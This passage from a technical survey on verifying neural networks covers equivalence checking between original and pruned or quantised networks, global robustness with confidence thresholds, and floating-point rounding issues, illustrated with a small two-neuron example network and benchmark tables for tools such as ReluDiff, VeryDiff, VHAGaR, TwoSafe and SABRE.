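If the winning class in f1 leads every other class by more than 2δ, a δ-equivalent f2 must choose the same class, because the winner's score can fall by at most δ and a rival's can rise by at most δ. This condition is not necessary. At radius 0.04 around (0.8, 0.4), N's margin falls to 0.12, which is less than 2 × 0.1, but N' still agrees with N everywhere in that region.

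### Exact encodings

An exact query about two networks contains the equations of both and gives them the same input variables. For 0.1-equivalence of N and N' at radius 0.15, it reads:

0.65 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.95 and 0.25 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.55

z = x1 + x2 − 1

h2 = ReLU(z) and h2' = ReLU(z + 0.1)

h2' − h2 > 0.1 or h2 − h2' > 0.1

In this square z is at least −0.1, so the neuron of N' is always on and only the neuron of N needs a split. If that neuron is on, the scores differ by exactly 0.1. If it is off, h2 is zero and h2' = z + 0.1 is at most 0.1. Neither case contains a witness, so the property holds. The query for top-1 equivalence adds the equation for h1 and replaces the last line with the condition that the two networks choose different classes. That query is satisfied by the earlier witness (0.8, 0.47).

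Researchers passed such queries to several kinds of solver. In 2018 Narodytska and colleagues translated binarised networks into Boolean formulas for a satisfiability solver. Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz (2020) defined top-1 equivalence and encoded ReLU networks as a mixed-integer program for the optimiser Gurobi, in a tool known in later comparisons as MILPEquiv. In 2021 Teuber and colleagues built NNEquiv, which propagates the input region through the networks, splits it in two wherever a ReLU can be either on or off, and uses a linear program to compare the networks on each piece. Eleftheriadis and colleagues (2022) used general SMT solvers.

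None of these methods can be fast on every pair of networks. If f2 always outputs zero, δ-equivalence means that the outputs of f1 stay between −δ and δ, which is an ordinary property of a single network. Comparing two networks is therefore at least as hard as verifying one. The 2021 work proved that deciding δ-equivalence of ReLU networks is coNP-complete. As with a single network, a violation is quick to check, but there is no known form of short certificate that can prove equivalence in every case where it holds.

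Teuber and colleagues settled an open question by proving that top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete as well. The known hardness proofs for single networks used conditions that allow equality, such as a sum that must be zero, but a violation of top-1 equivalence requires f2 to score some class *strictly* higher than the one f1 chose. They therefore first proved that queries containing only strict inequalities are NP-complete, and then turned those queries into comparisons of two networks.

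The worst cases can involve two unrelated networks. A pruned network usually shares most of its weights with the original, but the exact encodings don't use this overlap.

### Following the difference through the layers

Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, tested how well existing verifiers compare two networks when they ignore the similarity between them. They joined two identical copies of a network into one network that outputs the difference between their scores. This difference is zero for every input, but the verifier ReluVal failed to prove it within several hours. DeepPoly could not prove it at all, because it computes bounds only once and does not split the problem into smaller cases.

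The cause is visible when N and N' are bounded separately. At radius 0.08, the score of B lies between 0.04 and 0.36 in N and between 0.14 and 0.46 in N'. Subtracting the ranges puts the difference between 0.14 − 0.36 = −0.22 and 0.46 − 0.04 = 0.42. Reaching either extreme would require giving N and N' different inputs.

ReluDiff pairs each neuron with its counterpart and computes a range for their difference alongside the ranges for their values. This is *differential verification*. It goes through the networks as follows:

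1. Both networks receive the same input, so every difference starts at zero.
2. An edge with weight w in the old network and w' in the new one carries a value n in the old network and n' in the new one. The difference it passes on is w'·n' − w·n, which equals w'·(n' − n) + (w' − w)·n. The first part scales the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds what the changed weight contributes. The tool sums these over all incoming edges. If the networks have biases, their difference is added too.
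3. At a ReLU, the rule depends on whether each of the two neurons is on, off or unstable, which gives nine combinations. If both are on, the difference stays as it is. If both are off, it becomes zero. If one is on and the other off, it is plus or minus the value of the active neuron. The five combinations with an unstable neuron need an approximation.
4. If the range at the output lies within −δ to δ, the property holds. Otherwise the tool tests some sample inputs for a violation, and if it finds none, it splits the input region and starts again on each part.

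For the score of B, the weights are equal and the biases differ by 0.1. At radius 0.08, both neurons are on, so the difference is exactly 0.1. At radius 0.2, both neurons are unstable. ReLU(z + d) − ReLU(z) always lies between 0 and d, because a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or moves them further apart. The difference therefore lies between 0 and 0.1, which is again the exact range. Subtracting separately computed ranges would give −0.6 to 0.7.

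Paulsen and colleagues also work through a small network whose weights they round to whole numbers. A neuron that computes 1.9·x1 − 2.1·x2 becomes 2·x1 − 2·x2, so the difference is 0.1·x1 + 0.1·x2. This difference lies between 0.5 and 1.1 when x1 is between 4 and 6 and x2 is between 1 and 5. By the output layer, ReluDiff's range for the difference between the networks has grown to −0.53 to 6.81, while subtracting the two networks' separate output ranges gives −25.76 to 22.93.

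Comparing two networks also calls for a different way of choosing which input's range to split. A verifier for one network often splits the input that most affects the output, which it estimates by multiplying the width of the input's range by the gradient. ReluDiff instead multiplies the width by the difference between the two networks' gradients. In an example by Paulsen and colleagues, the single-network rule gives x1 a value of 1.65 and x2 a value of 0.5, so it splits x1. ReluDiff splits x2, because the two networks differ mainly in how their outputs depend on x2.

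For the experiments, they shortened the weights of 49 networks from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers and allowed 30 minutes per query. The table counts the proofs:

| Networks and inputs | Queries | ReluDiff | ReluVal | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 142 | 123 | 69 | 8 |
| Digits, 300 neurons, every pixel ±3 | 100 | 100 | 47 | 34 |
| Digits, 1,024 neurons, every pixel ±3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
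| Digits, 4,096 neurons, every pixel ±3 | 100 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Digits, all three networks, three pixels free | 300 | 300 | 297 | 280 |
| Activity recognition from phone sensors, 500 neurons | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

On one ACAS Xu property, ReluDiff handled all 42 networks in under a minute, dividing the input regions into about 66,000 parts, while ReluVal needed more than six hours and 66 million parts. The fourth row shows the method's limit, and the fifth shows that general verifiers perform well when only three pixels can change. The digit networks' scores, which typically lie between −10 and 10, had to agree to within 1. This tolerance is loose, and as N and N' show, it does not guarantee that two networks choose the same class.

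### Tighter bounds on the difference

At an unstable neuron, ReluDiff often has to replace an expression in the inputs with two numbers. The bounds in later layers then no longer reflect how the difference depends on the input, and errors that would have cancelled add up. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) keeps more of this information in two ways. It bounds the function ReLU(n + d) − ReLU(n) between tilted planes instead of horizontal ones, so the bounds still depend on n and d. For some unstable neurons, it also introduces a variable for the difference at that neuron. If the same difference reaches the output along two paths with opposite signs, the variable cancels.

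They applied the methods in turn to a network with four hidden neurons and a copy with rounded weights:

| Method | Lower bound on the difference | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting separate bounds | −21.83 | 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 | 2.56 |
| Tilted planes | −1.97 | 1.42 |
| Tilted planes and a new variable | −1.65 | 1.18 |

Giving every unstable neuron a new variable can make the result worse and takes more computing time, so NeuroDiff uses rules of thumb to choose which neurons get one. Paulsen and Wang report that NeuroDiff is up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff.

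VeryDiff, the tool of Teuber and colleagues, tracks differences with *zonotopes*. A zonotope describes a set by a centre plus a weighted sum of variables that each range from −1 to 1. The square of radius 0.2 around (0.8, 0.4) is

x1 = 0.8 + 0.2·e1 and x2 = 0.4 + 0.2·e2

Weighted sums keep this form exactly, so N's second neuron receives 0.2 + 0.2·e1 + 0.2·e2. An unstable ReLU needs an approximation, and the error becomes a new variable. The result is about 0.225 + 0.15·e1 + 0.15·e2 + 0.075·e3 for N and about 0.306 + 0.175·e1 + 0.175·e2 + 0.044·e4 for N'. Subtracting N from N' cancels most of e1 and e2, but e3 and e4 are separate errors and don't cancel, so the difference ranges from −0.09 to 0.25. This range is much narrower than the −0.6 to 0.7 from plain intervals, though still wider than the true 0 to 0.1.

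VeryDiff therefore uses a third zonotope for the difference. It starts at zero and follows ReluDiff's rule for weighted sums. When both neurons are unstable, a sloped band encloses the new difference. For example, if the difference d before the ReLU lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the difference afterwards lies within 0.05 of d/2. For N and N' at radius 0.2, where d is always 0.1, the band gives exactly 0 to 0.1.

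If the bounds are inconclusive, VeryDiff halves the range of one input and repeats the analysis. It never splits on neurons, and Teuber and colleagues do not claim that it is complete.

One experiment compared VeryDiff with other tools, including Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, on pruned networks, with two minutes per query. The ACAS Xu networks had 5% to 30% of their neurons removed, and their outputs had to stay within 0.05 of the original networks' outputs. The digit-recognition networks had 5% of their neurons removed, and their outputs had to stay within 1 of the originals.

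| Tool | ACAS Xu: proofs | ACAS Xu: witnesses | Digits: proofs | Digits: witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | not run in full | not run in full |
| Total queries | 306 | | 701 | |

NeuroDiff is missing from the comparison because its code checks only one output, usually the predicted class. On that easier property, VeryDiff produced 169 proofs for ACAS Xu to NeuroDiff's 121, with a median speed-up of 43 times. For digits, it produced 457 proofs to NeuroDiff's 410, with a median speed-up of 4.5 times.

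Early work found it inefficient to join two networks into one and use a general verifier, but Habeeb and Prabhakar (2024) questioned this finding. VeryDiff's lead in proofs supports using specialised tools, at least for networks with similar weights. The size of that lead is less certain, because all tools ran on a single processor thread, while α,β-CROWN normally gets much of its speed from graphics processors. α,β-CROWN also found more witnesses on the digit networks, probably because it uses gradient attacks, which VeryDiff lacks.

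### Where tracking the difference does not help

To isolate the effect of the third zonotope, Teuber and colleagues ran VeryDiff again without it. The tool then subtracted the two networks' own zonotopes, as in the example above. The numbers of proofs were:

| Property | Networks | With the difference zonotope | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ-equivalence | ACAS Xu, pruned | 150 | 149 |
| δ-equivalence | Digits, pruned | 352 | 23 |
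| δ-equivalence | Digits, pruned and retrained | 484 | 106 |
| Top-1 equivalence | Digits, pruned | 885 | 895 |
| Top-1 equivalence | Digits, pruned and retrained | 1,401 | 1,433 |

For δ-equivalence, the gain on images is large and persists after retraining, but for top-1 equivalence there is a small loss. The extra computation slows the tool, so it explores fewer parts of the input region before the time limit.

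N and N' illustrate the reason. Let m be A's margin in N. The difference bound says that A's margin in N' lies between m − 0.1 and m. If N chooses A, we know only that m is at least zero, so the margin in N' is at least −0.1 and N' could still choose B. At radius 0.04, the networks do agree, but the proof bounds each network's margin separately and doesn't use the difference bound.

Teuber and colleagues argue that every form of differential verification has this limitation, whatever shapes it uses for the bounds. Top-1 equivalence requires that the winning class's lead not be negative in either network. A bound showing that the lead changes by at most 0.1 between the networks helps only if the lead in the first network is at least 0.1.

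### Agreement where the old network is confident

Their remedy is to ask for agreement only where the old network is confident. Classifiers commonly turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class i the probability

e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + …)

The new property, which Teuber and colleagues call δ-Top-1 equivalence, requires f2 to choose the same class as f1 wherever f1 gives its class a probability of at least c (their δ). This threshold is at least one half, so at most one class can exceed it.

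If the top class has a softmax probability of at least c, its logit exceeds every other logit by at least ln(c/(1 − c)). The solver can use this linear condition in place of the softmax, and the two are equivalent when there are only two classes. For N and N', the required lead of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of 0.525, so N' predicts the same class as N wherever N gives that class at least this probability. This holds for every possible input, whereas plain top-1 equivalence fails for some input within 0.08 of (0.8, 0.4).

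With more than two classes, the linear condition also admits some inputs on which f1's confidence is below the threshold. For five classes and c = 0.9, it requires the top class to lead each rival by 2.2, but a class with exactly that lead over all four has a probability of only 0.69. A proof still covers every input above the threshold, but a witness may fall below it, so VeryDiff has to check the real probability. The approximation improves as the threshold rises, and at c = 0.99 the lowest admitted probability is 0.96.

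Teuber and colleagues tested the property on networks that classify jets, or sprays of particles, from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. The collider produces more data than ordinary computers can process, so custom hardware must discard most of it under strict time limits, which favors small networks. They pruned four networks by 10% to 50%, retrained them briefly and wrote 1,600 queries. The input regions were boxes extending up to three standard deviations from the average input, far larger than the usual small ball around one example.

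VeryDiff found inputs on which the networks disagree for 1,427 of the queries. Many of these disagreements were to be expected, because the accuracy of several pruned networks had dropped from about 75% to less than 50%. VeryDiff proved the property in 77 cases, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN, and on queries that both tools proved, its median speed-up over α,β-CROWN was 324.5 times.

Without the difference zonotope, VeryDiff still proved 73, so tracking the difference mattered more for speed than for the number of proofs. The speedup depended on the threshold. At c = 0.99, one query ran 677 times faster. Near c = 1, the condition excludes so much of the region that the remaining queries are easy anyway. In one case with c = 0.9, the full method finished in 300 seconds, while the version without the difference zonotope had covered only 19% of the region after ten minutes and four times as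 many splits.

A second test used networks that distinguish two varieties of rice. The median speed-up was above 100 when the absolute changes in the weights summed to less than 20, and the speed-up shrank as the changes grew. It was also smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two, perhaps because approximation errors build up from layer to layer.

The guarantee does not cover inputs on which the old network is unsure, and a new network that satisfies it repeats any error the old one makes with confidence. Teuber and colleagues accept these limits because they aim to preserve the behaviour of a network the user already trusts. Finding a violation of the new property is also NP-hard. Their proof builds an f1 that always chooses the first class with probability c, and an f2 that chooses a different class exactly on the inputs that are witnesses for an ordinary single-network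 query.

### When the arithmetic changes too

ReluDiff's experiments shortened the weights to 16 bits but treated all other arithmetic as exact. A quantised network usually rounds its intermediate results as well. Suppose a version of N rounds every hidden value to the nearest tenth. At (0.8, 0.47), N gives A 0.33 and B 0.27. The rounded version has the same weights but gives both 0.3, so its decision is a tie.

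QEBVerif (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2023) bounds this kind of quantisation error for networks that round both weights and intermediate values. It first computes a range for the difference between the original and quantised networks, layer by layer, much as ReluDiff does, but also accounts for rounding. If this range is too wide, it encodes the remaining question as a mixed-integer program. The combination is sound and complete, but only for quantised networks, so Teuber and colleagues could not include QEBVerif in their comparison.

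They also left ReluDiff's quantised benchmarks out of their tests. The available equivalence verifiers do not treat rounding rigorously. ReluDiff rounds its bounds outwards to cover errors in the verifier's calculations, but this does not account for rounding when the network runs. This omission matters most when the difference being checked is as small as the rounding errors.

Engineers also modify networks so that a server can run them on encrypted data without being able to read it. CKKS, a popular encryption scheme for this, can add, multiply and rotate lists of numbers but cannot compute a ReLU, so they replace each ReLU with a polynomial that is accurate only within a chosen range. Outside that range, the polynomial's error grows quickly. In *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) showed that ranges estimated from sample inputs are unsafe. On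 one network for CIFAR-10 photographs, small changes to ordinary images pushed about 47% of them out of range and corrupted the output. The researchers used differential verification to compute ranges that no allowed input can exceed and to bound how far the polynomial network's output can differ from the original's. Encryption also adds random noise, which is a separate source of error.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to two runs of the same network on different inputs.

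### Checking two implementations of one model

A similar-sounding question arises for large language models because the same model, with the same weights, often exists in two programs, such as the reference version in the Transformers library and a faster one in the serving system vLLM. A bug in either can change the output without causing a crash. In *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026) check whether the two programs compute the same mathematical function.

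Emerge represents each program as a graph of operations and stores both graphs in an *e-graph*, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal. It first matches the programs' inputs and weights. If one program stores a matrix with its rows and columns swapped, Emerge detects this by comparing the values and records how the two matrices are related. Whenever two operations of the same kind have equal inputs, it merges their outputs into one group.

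Where the operations differ, Emerge runs both programs and looks for intermediate results that match within a tolerance of 0.01 by default. It then proposes a general rule to explain the match. In the language model GPT-2, for instance, one program multiplies by a matrix and adds a bias with the operation "addmm", while the other uses "linear" with the matrix transposed. Emerge can reuse an accepted rule in every later layer. It declares the programs equivalent if the final outputs are in the same group, and otherwise reports the first mismatch that best explains the failure.

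The strength of that verdict depends on the rules. An SMT solver proves some of them, such as the rule that cutting a table of exactly 1,536 columns into pieces 512 columns wide is the same as cutting it into three equal parts. It cannot analyse operations that are opaque blocks of optimised code, such as vLLM's attention step. Emerge tests the rules for these on random inputs, so a verdict that relies on them is not a proof. Zhan and colleagues report that the tool still detected 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new issues that developers confirmed.

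Emerge rewrites one program into the other without bounding a network's outputs over a region of inputs, so it handles models far larger than any that VeryDiff has compared. The rewriting can succeed only if the two programs are meant to compute the same function. Given N and N', Emerge would fail to merge the outputs because the biases −1 and −0.9 don't match. It can't show that the scores stay within 0.1 of each other, or that the classes agree wherever N is at least 52.5% confident.

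## Robustness at every input, 2017 to 2026

An equivalence query gives two networks the same input. A *global robustness* query gives one network two inputs, x and y, and leaves both of them free. For N on inputs between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.05, the simplest version is:

0 ≤ x1, x2, y1, y2 ≤ 1

−0.05 ≤ x1 − y1 ≤ 0.05 and −0.05 ≤ x2 − y2 ≤ 0.05

N chooses A at x and B at y

A global robustness query lets the solver choose any x in the region, whereas a local query fixes x in advance. A proof would therefore cover every input in the region, including those that nobody has collected yet.

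### Why the plain version fails

No such proof exists for N. At (0.8, 0.49), N gives A a score of 0.31 and B a score of 0.29, but the scores are swapped at (0.8, 0.51), only 0.02 away.

If a classifier uses more than one class on a region without gaps, the region contains two inputs less than ε apart with different classes. A path through the region from an input of one class to an input of another can be marked at points less than ε apart. Because the two ends have different classes, the class must change between some pair of neighbouring points, and that pair is a witness. Better training cannot prevent this, since only a network that gives every input the same class passes.

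Some input regions have gaps because a feature such as marital status takes only a few values. According to Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, two earlier methods divided the inputs by such features and compared only inputs within the same part. The network must then assign the same class to every input in a part, which rules out any network whose answer depends on a continuous quantity like income.

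### Two repairs

A ReLU network's scores are continuous, so the top two scores are nearly equal close to a decision boundary. This makes two weaker properties possible.

The first ignores classes and bounds the change in the output. A network is *(ε, δ)-globally robust* for class j on a region if

|f_j(x) − f_j(y)| ≤ δ for all x and y in the region with ‖x − y‖∞ ≤ ε

In N, the input of each hidden neuron is the sum or difference of the two coordinates, plus a constant. This input changes by at most 2ε, and a ReLU never enlarges a change. Both scores therefore satisfy the property with δ = 2ε.

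The second repair keeps the classes but asks for agreement only where the network is confident at x. One measure of confidence is the margin:

if the margin at x is above c and ‖x − y‖∞ ≤ ε, then x and y have the same class

N's margin is 1 − 2·x2 where both neurons are on, x1 − x2 where only the first is on, 1 − x1 − x2 where only the second is on, and zero elsewhere. A perturbation of size ε changes each of these expressions by at most 2ε, so at ε = 0.05 every input with a margin above 0.1 is safe. The threshold cannot be lower, because (0.8, 0.46) has a margin of 0.08 and increasing x2 by 0.05 gives (0.8, 0.51), which N classifies as B.

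Converting one property into the other loses precision. As with δ-equivalence, a bound of 0.1 on the change in each score guarantees that the class stays the same only for margins above 0.2. This threshold is stricter than N needs, because no change of 0.05 per coordinate both lowers one of its scores by 0.1 and raises the other by 0.1. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) argue in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* that users of a classifier want to know whether its decision can change, which a bound on the outputs does not establish.

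### The cost of a second copy

To pose either question exactly, we write the network's equations twice, once for x and once for y. Katz and colleagues did this for the output-change property in 2017. The second copy doubles the number of ReLUs, which squares the number of on/off combinations, from 4 to 16 for N and from about 10⁹⁰ to 10¹⁸⁰ for a network with 300 ReLUs.

A larger region also makes the problem harder. Within 0.08 of (0.8, 0.4), both of N's neurons are always on, so a solver has no cases to split. Over the whole unit square, both neurons are unstable (on for some inputs and off for others) in each of the two copies of N.

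*Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) bounds the difference between each neuron's values in the two copies of the network, much as ReluDiff does for two different networks. For N at ε = 0.05, this limits the change in each score to 0.1, whereas computing ranges for each copy separately gives a limit of 1.

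### The smallest safe margin

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier, VHAGaR, finds the confidence threshold instead of checking a given one. For a class and a kind of change, it looks for the smallest margin above which no input can lose its class. Stated directly, this is "the smallest c such that, for all x and all allowed changes, …", and mixed-integer solvers do not accept "for all" over a continuous range. VHAGaR therefore looks for the most confident input that a change can still flip. For N and class A this is:

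maximise the margin of A at x, subject to

x and y lie in the unit square and differ by at most 0.05 in each coordinate

the margin of A at y is at most zero

The answer is 0.1, which the solver reaches at x2 = 0.45 and y2 = 0.5. If the solver stops early, it still returns lower and upper bounds on the threshold.

VHAGaR handles changes in the L∞ norm and six visible kinds, including brightness, shifts of the image and blacking out a patch. Two additions make the search faster:

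- **Shared neurons.** If the change blackens one pixel, all the other pixels are equal in x and y. Any first-layer neuron that does not read the blackened pixel has the same value in both copies, so one on/off switch can serve for both. In a small example with four neurons in the first layer, this removes three switches.
- **An attack without a starting image.** An ordinary attack changes a given image. VHAGaR starts from a set of inputs with a wide range of margins and adjusts the inputs themselves as well as the changes, looking for confident inputs that a change can flip. The best one gives the solver an early lower limit, and the neuron states that most of them share suggest where to search first.

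With three hours per query, the average gap between VHAGaR's limits was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for the general verifier Marabou. One test measured how confident a digit network can be that an image shows a 2 and still call it a 3 when a 3 × 3 square at the centre turns black. VHAGaR found the exact threshold. The same encoding without the two additions left a gap of 10.1.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also tried to estimate the threshold by testing the robustness of sampled inputs, which can only raise its lower limit. VHAGaR's lower limits were 9.2 times as high as those from dataset images and 25.6 times as high as those from random inputs, so the samples had missed failures in which the network was much more confident.

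### Confidence as a probability

In 2024, Athavale and colleagues measured confidence by the softmax probability of the top class. Their method gives Marabou two copies of the network. Marabou has no constraint for "the classes differ", so the method runs one query per class.

Marabou also cannot handle softmax. The probability of a class depends on its lead over a smooth combination of all the other scores, and the method replaces this combination by the highest of them. It then replaces the remaining S-shaped curve by 35 straight segments, each within 0.005 of the curve. For n classes, the total error is at most

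(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 0.01

The approximation error can reach 0.01 with two classes and 0.34 with five. With five classes, proving the property for confidence above 0.9 therefore requires the approximated network to satisfy it for confidence above about 0.56, which is a much stronger requirement.

The tests used four networks of up to 50 neurons, trained on data about credit risk, income, reoffending and law students. For the credit network, Marabou found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved the property above 0.75. The other three networks passed at every threshold above 0.5. That result is surprisingly strong, because a two-class network always gives its top class a probability of at least 0.5. A network can pass at such low thresholds if its scores change very slowly near the boundary, or if it gives nearly every input the same class.

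The same query expresses a form of fairness when x and y must differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and be close in everything else. For the reoffending network, some people's predicted class changed with their ethnicity even though the network was more than 99% confident. Marabou took nearly three hours to prove that this cannot happen above 99.9% confidence.

A proof can be worthless if the confidence threshold is too high. On the unit square, N's margin never exceeds 1, so its confidence never exceeds 0.73. A query that requires a confidence of 0.75 is therefore unsatisfiable for every ε, even if y may be anywhere in the square. Users can rule out this problem by checking that some input reaches the threshold.

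### Requiring confidence at both inputs

Suppose a network is 95% sure that an image shows a dog, and a small change makes it 60% sure of a cat. The property described so far counts this as a violation, but the changed image does no harm if the system passes every answer below 80% confidence to a person. In 2026 Athavale and colleagues therefore proposed a *symmetric* version, which forbids a change of class only if the network is confident at both x and y. N violates this version only if its margin moves from more than c in favor of A to more than c in favor of B, a change of more than 2c. At ε = 0.05 this is impossible for c = 0.05, half the earlier threshold.

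Their tool, TwoSafe, extends the difference zonotopes of VeryDiff to two runs of one network. The difference no longer starts at zero, because the two inputs are close but not equal. For a coordinate between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05, it writes

x = 0.5 + 0.475·e1 + 0.025·e2 and y = 0.5 + 0.475·e1 + 0.025·e3

where e1, e2 and e3 each range from −1 to 1. The shared e1 moves both points together, while e2 and e3 move them apart by at most 0.05. Between them they produce exactly the allowed pairs.

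TwoSafe splits the range of e1, e2 or e3 rather than the range of both inputs. If it cut the range of both inputs at 0.5 and checked each half separately, it would never consider 0.49 and 0.51 as a pair. Cutting e1 at zero gives one part that covers 0 to 0.525 and another that covers 0.475 to 1, so both contain that pair.

Athavale and colleagues tested confidence thresholds between 0.6 and 0.99, with two hours per query. The table gives the lowest threshold that TwoSafe proved:

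| Network | ReLUs | ε | Confident at x only | Confident at both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Particle jets | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

The 2024 method proved only the law-student queries. On the others, it ran out of time or memory, or returned witnesses that were false.

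For activity recognition at ε = 0.01, TwoSafe found a pair of inputs that violates the symmetric property at a threshold of 0.6. The same pair also violates the original property, which the tool had run out of memory trying to check.

The number of ReLUs does not determine how hard a proof is. All the proofs for activity recognition, with 561 inputs, took seconds and needed no splits, while one ACAS Xu proof took almost two hours and 168,798 splits. The ACAS Xu network is deeper, and the activity network had been trained with a penalty on large weights, which tends to help verifiers. The ACAS Xu results are also the most likely to be vacuous, because TwoSafe found no ACAS Xu input that reaches the required confidence. They cover only a part of the input space in which three of the five inputs hardly vary.

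### Splitting on differences

Earlier branch-and-bound tools split a query on whether a neuron is on or off. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, which splits on whether a neuron's input is larger in the first run or the second.

N shows why this can help. If the two coordinates change by d1 and d2, each between −0.05 and 0.05, the first neuron's input changes by d1 − d2 and the second's by d1 + d2, so either may rise or fall by up to 0.1. If the signs of these changes are unknown, a sloped band like VeryDiff's allows the margin to change by up to 0.15, although the true maximum is 0.1.

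Now split on both signs:

- If both inputs rise, each score rises by between 0 and 0.1, so the margin changes by at most 0.1. The same holds if both fall.
- If the first rises and the second falls, the score of A rises by at most d1 − d2 and that of B falls by at most −(d1 + d2). The margin rises by at most −2·d2, which is at most 0.1. The opposite case is the mirror image.

Four cases prove the exact bound for the whole unit square, and none of them fixes a neuron as on or off.

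This kind of splitting does not always succeed, and Fukuda and colleagues describe SABRE as incomplete. For example, a network that computes ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) returns z, so its output rises by 0.1 when z rises by 0.1. If a tool uses only the fact that z rises by 0.1, it can show that ReLU(z) rises by 0 to 0.1 and ReLU(−z) falls by 0 to 0.1. This gives a bound of 0.2 on the output change, and there is no sign left to split on. To prove the true bound of 0.1, the tool would also have to use the fact that only one of the two neurons can be on at a time.

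SABRE first runs RaVeN, an earlier tool that computes bounds without splitting. If these fail, it estimates how much each possible split would tighten the final bound and makes the most promising one. The researchers compared it with three variants on 817 queries about the output-change property. Two split on individual neurons, and the third chose differences at random. The columns after RaVeN count additional queries solved:

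| Networks | Queries | RaVeN | SABRE | On/off, usual choice | On/off, choice using differences | Random differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 | 9 | 44 |
| Digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 23 | 27 | 44 |
| Digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 28 | 31 | 8 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 | 23 | 9 |
| Total | 817 | 115 | 204 | 93 | 98 | 116 |

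SABRE and RaVeN together left 498 queries unsolved. On CIFAR-10, on/off splitting did better than SABRE, mainly because of the queries with the smallest ε. At ε = 1/256, each on/off variant solved 16 queries and SABRE solved 5, but at ε = 3/256 each variant solved 4 and SABRE solved 8. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-10 network has so many unstable neurons that a single split achieves little when the differences are small. They did not test exact solvers, which they consider too slow for these networks.

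For images, these "global" queries are restricted to a small box around a chosen image. Both x and y must be within 12 brightness levels of that image in every pixel. A proof covers all pairs in that box and no others.

### One change for many inputs

A *universal perturbation* is a single change that makes a network misclassify many inputs, like a sticker that causes an error on any road sign. The query is to find one change d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε, that makes the network misclassify every input in a fixed list. It needs one copy of the network per input, and all copies share d.

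Separate local queries cannot determine whether a single perturbation causes misclassification on several inputs. N classifies (0.8, 0.45) as A and (0.8, 0.55) as B. Suppose both classifications are correct. Each input has an adversarial example within a radius of 0.06, so neither is locally robust at that radius. But misclassifying the first requires raising x2 by more than 0.05, while misclassifying the second requires lowering it by more than 0.05. No single perturbation does both, so the universal query is unsatisfiable.

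RABBit, which Suresh, Banerjee and Singh published in 2024, uses branch and bound for such queries, splitting on individual neurons. Fukuda and colleagues could not compare SABRE with RABBit directly because the two tools check different properties, so they built the on/off variants to imitate RABBit's strategy.

### A global verdict or many local ones

Proofs for 10,000 test images cover only the small balls around those images. For each new image, the user has to run the verifier again, which may take minutes. With a global threshold, the user runs the network once and compares the margin with the threshold. For example, N gives (0.3, 0.1) a margin of 0.2, which exceeds the threshold for ε = 0.05, so its class is safe without running a solver.

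An input whose margin is below the threshold may still be robust. N gives (0.4, 0.32) a margin of 0.08, below the threshold of 0.1, but N predicts B only where x2 is above 0.5, so this input has no adversarial example within 0.05. Only a local query shows this, because the global threshold depends on the worst input in the whole region.

For image classifiers, that worst input may be meaningless noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen acknowledge that their property covers such inputs and that excluding them would require a formal description of meaningful images, which generally does not exist. A few such inputs can therefore raise the threshold so high that most real photographs fall below it. A user can check this by counting the test images that exceed it.

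Local queries are also feasible for far larger networks. α,β-CROWN has answered them for the image classifier VGG-16, while the largest network in the TwoSafe experiments has 500 ReLUs.

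## When an answer can be trusted, 2020 to 2026

A user who relies on a global threshold does not run the solver again, so an error in the proof of that threshold would affect every later input. A user can confirm a witness by running the network on it. This does not work for an unsatisfiable verdict, so the user has to trust the solver or ask for evidence that a second program can check.

Even the check of a witness assumes that the solver and the network do the same arithmetic, and usually they don't.

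### What rounding does to a tie

Most solvers treat a network as a function on the real numbers, but the program that runs the network uses floating-point numbers and rounds after each operation. Networks often run in single precision, which keeps about seven decimal digits. Because of the rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. According to Roy and colleagues, the first version of the competition's query language had no way to state which kind of numbers a query was about.

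At (0.8, 0.5), N's two scores are 0.8 − 0.5 and 0.8 + 0.5 − 1, both exactly 0.3. The scores also tie at (0.71, 0.5), where both are 0.21. In single precision, the result depends on how the program computes the score of B:

| Arithmetic | At (0.8, 0.5) | At (0.71, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Tie | Tie |
| Single precision, x1 + x2 first, then − 1 | A wins by 0.00000006 | B wins by 0.00000006 |
| Single precision, x2 − 1 first, then + x1 | Tie | Tie |

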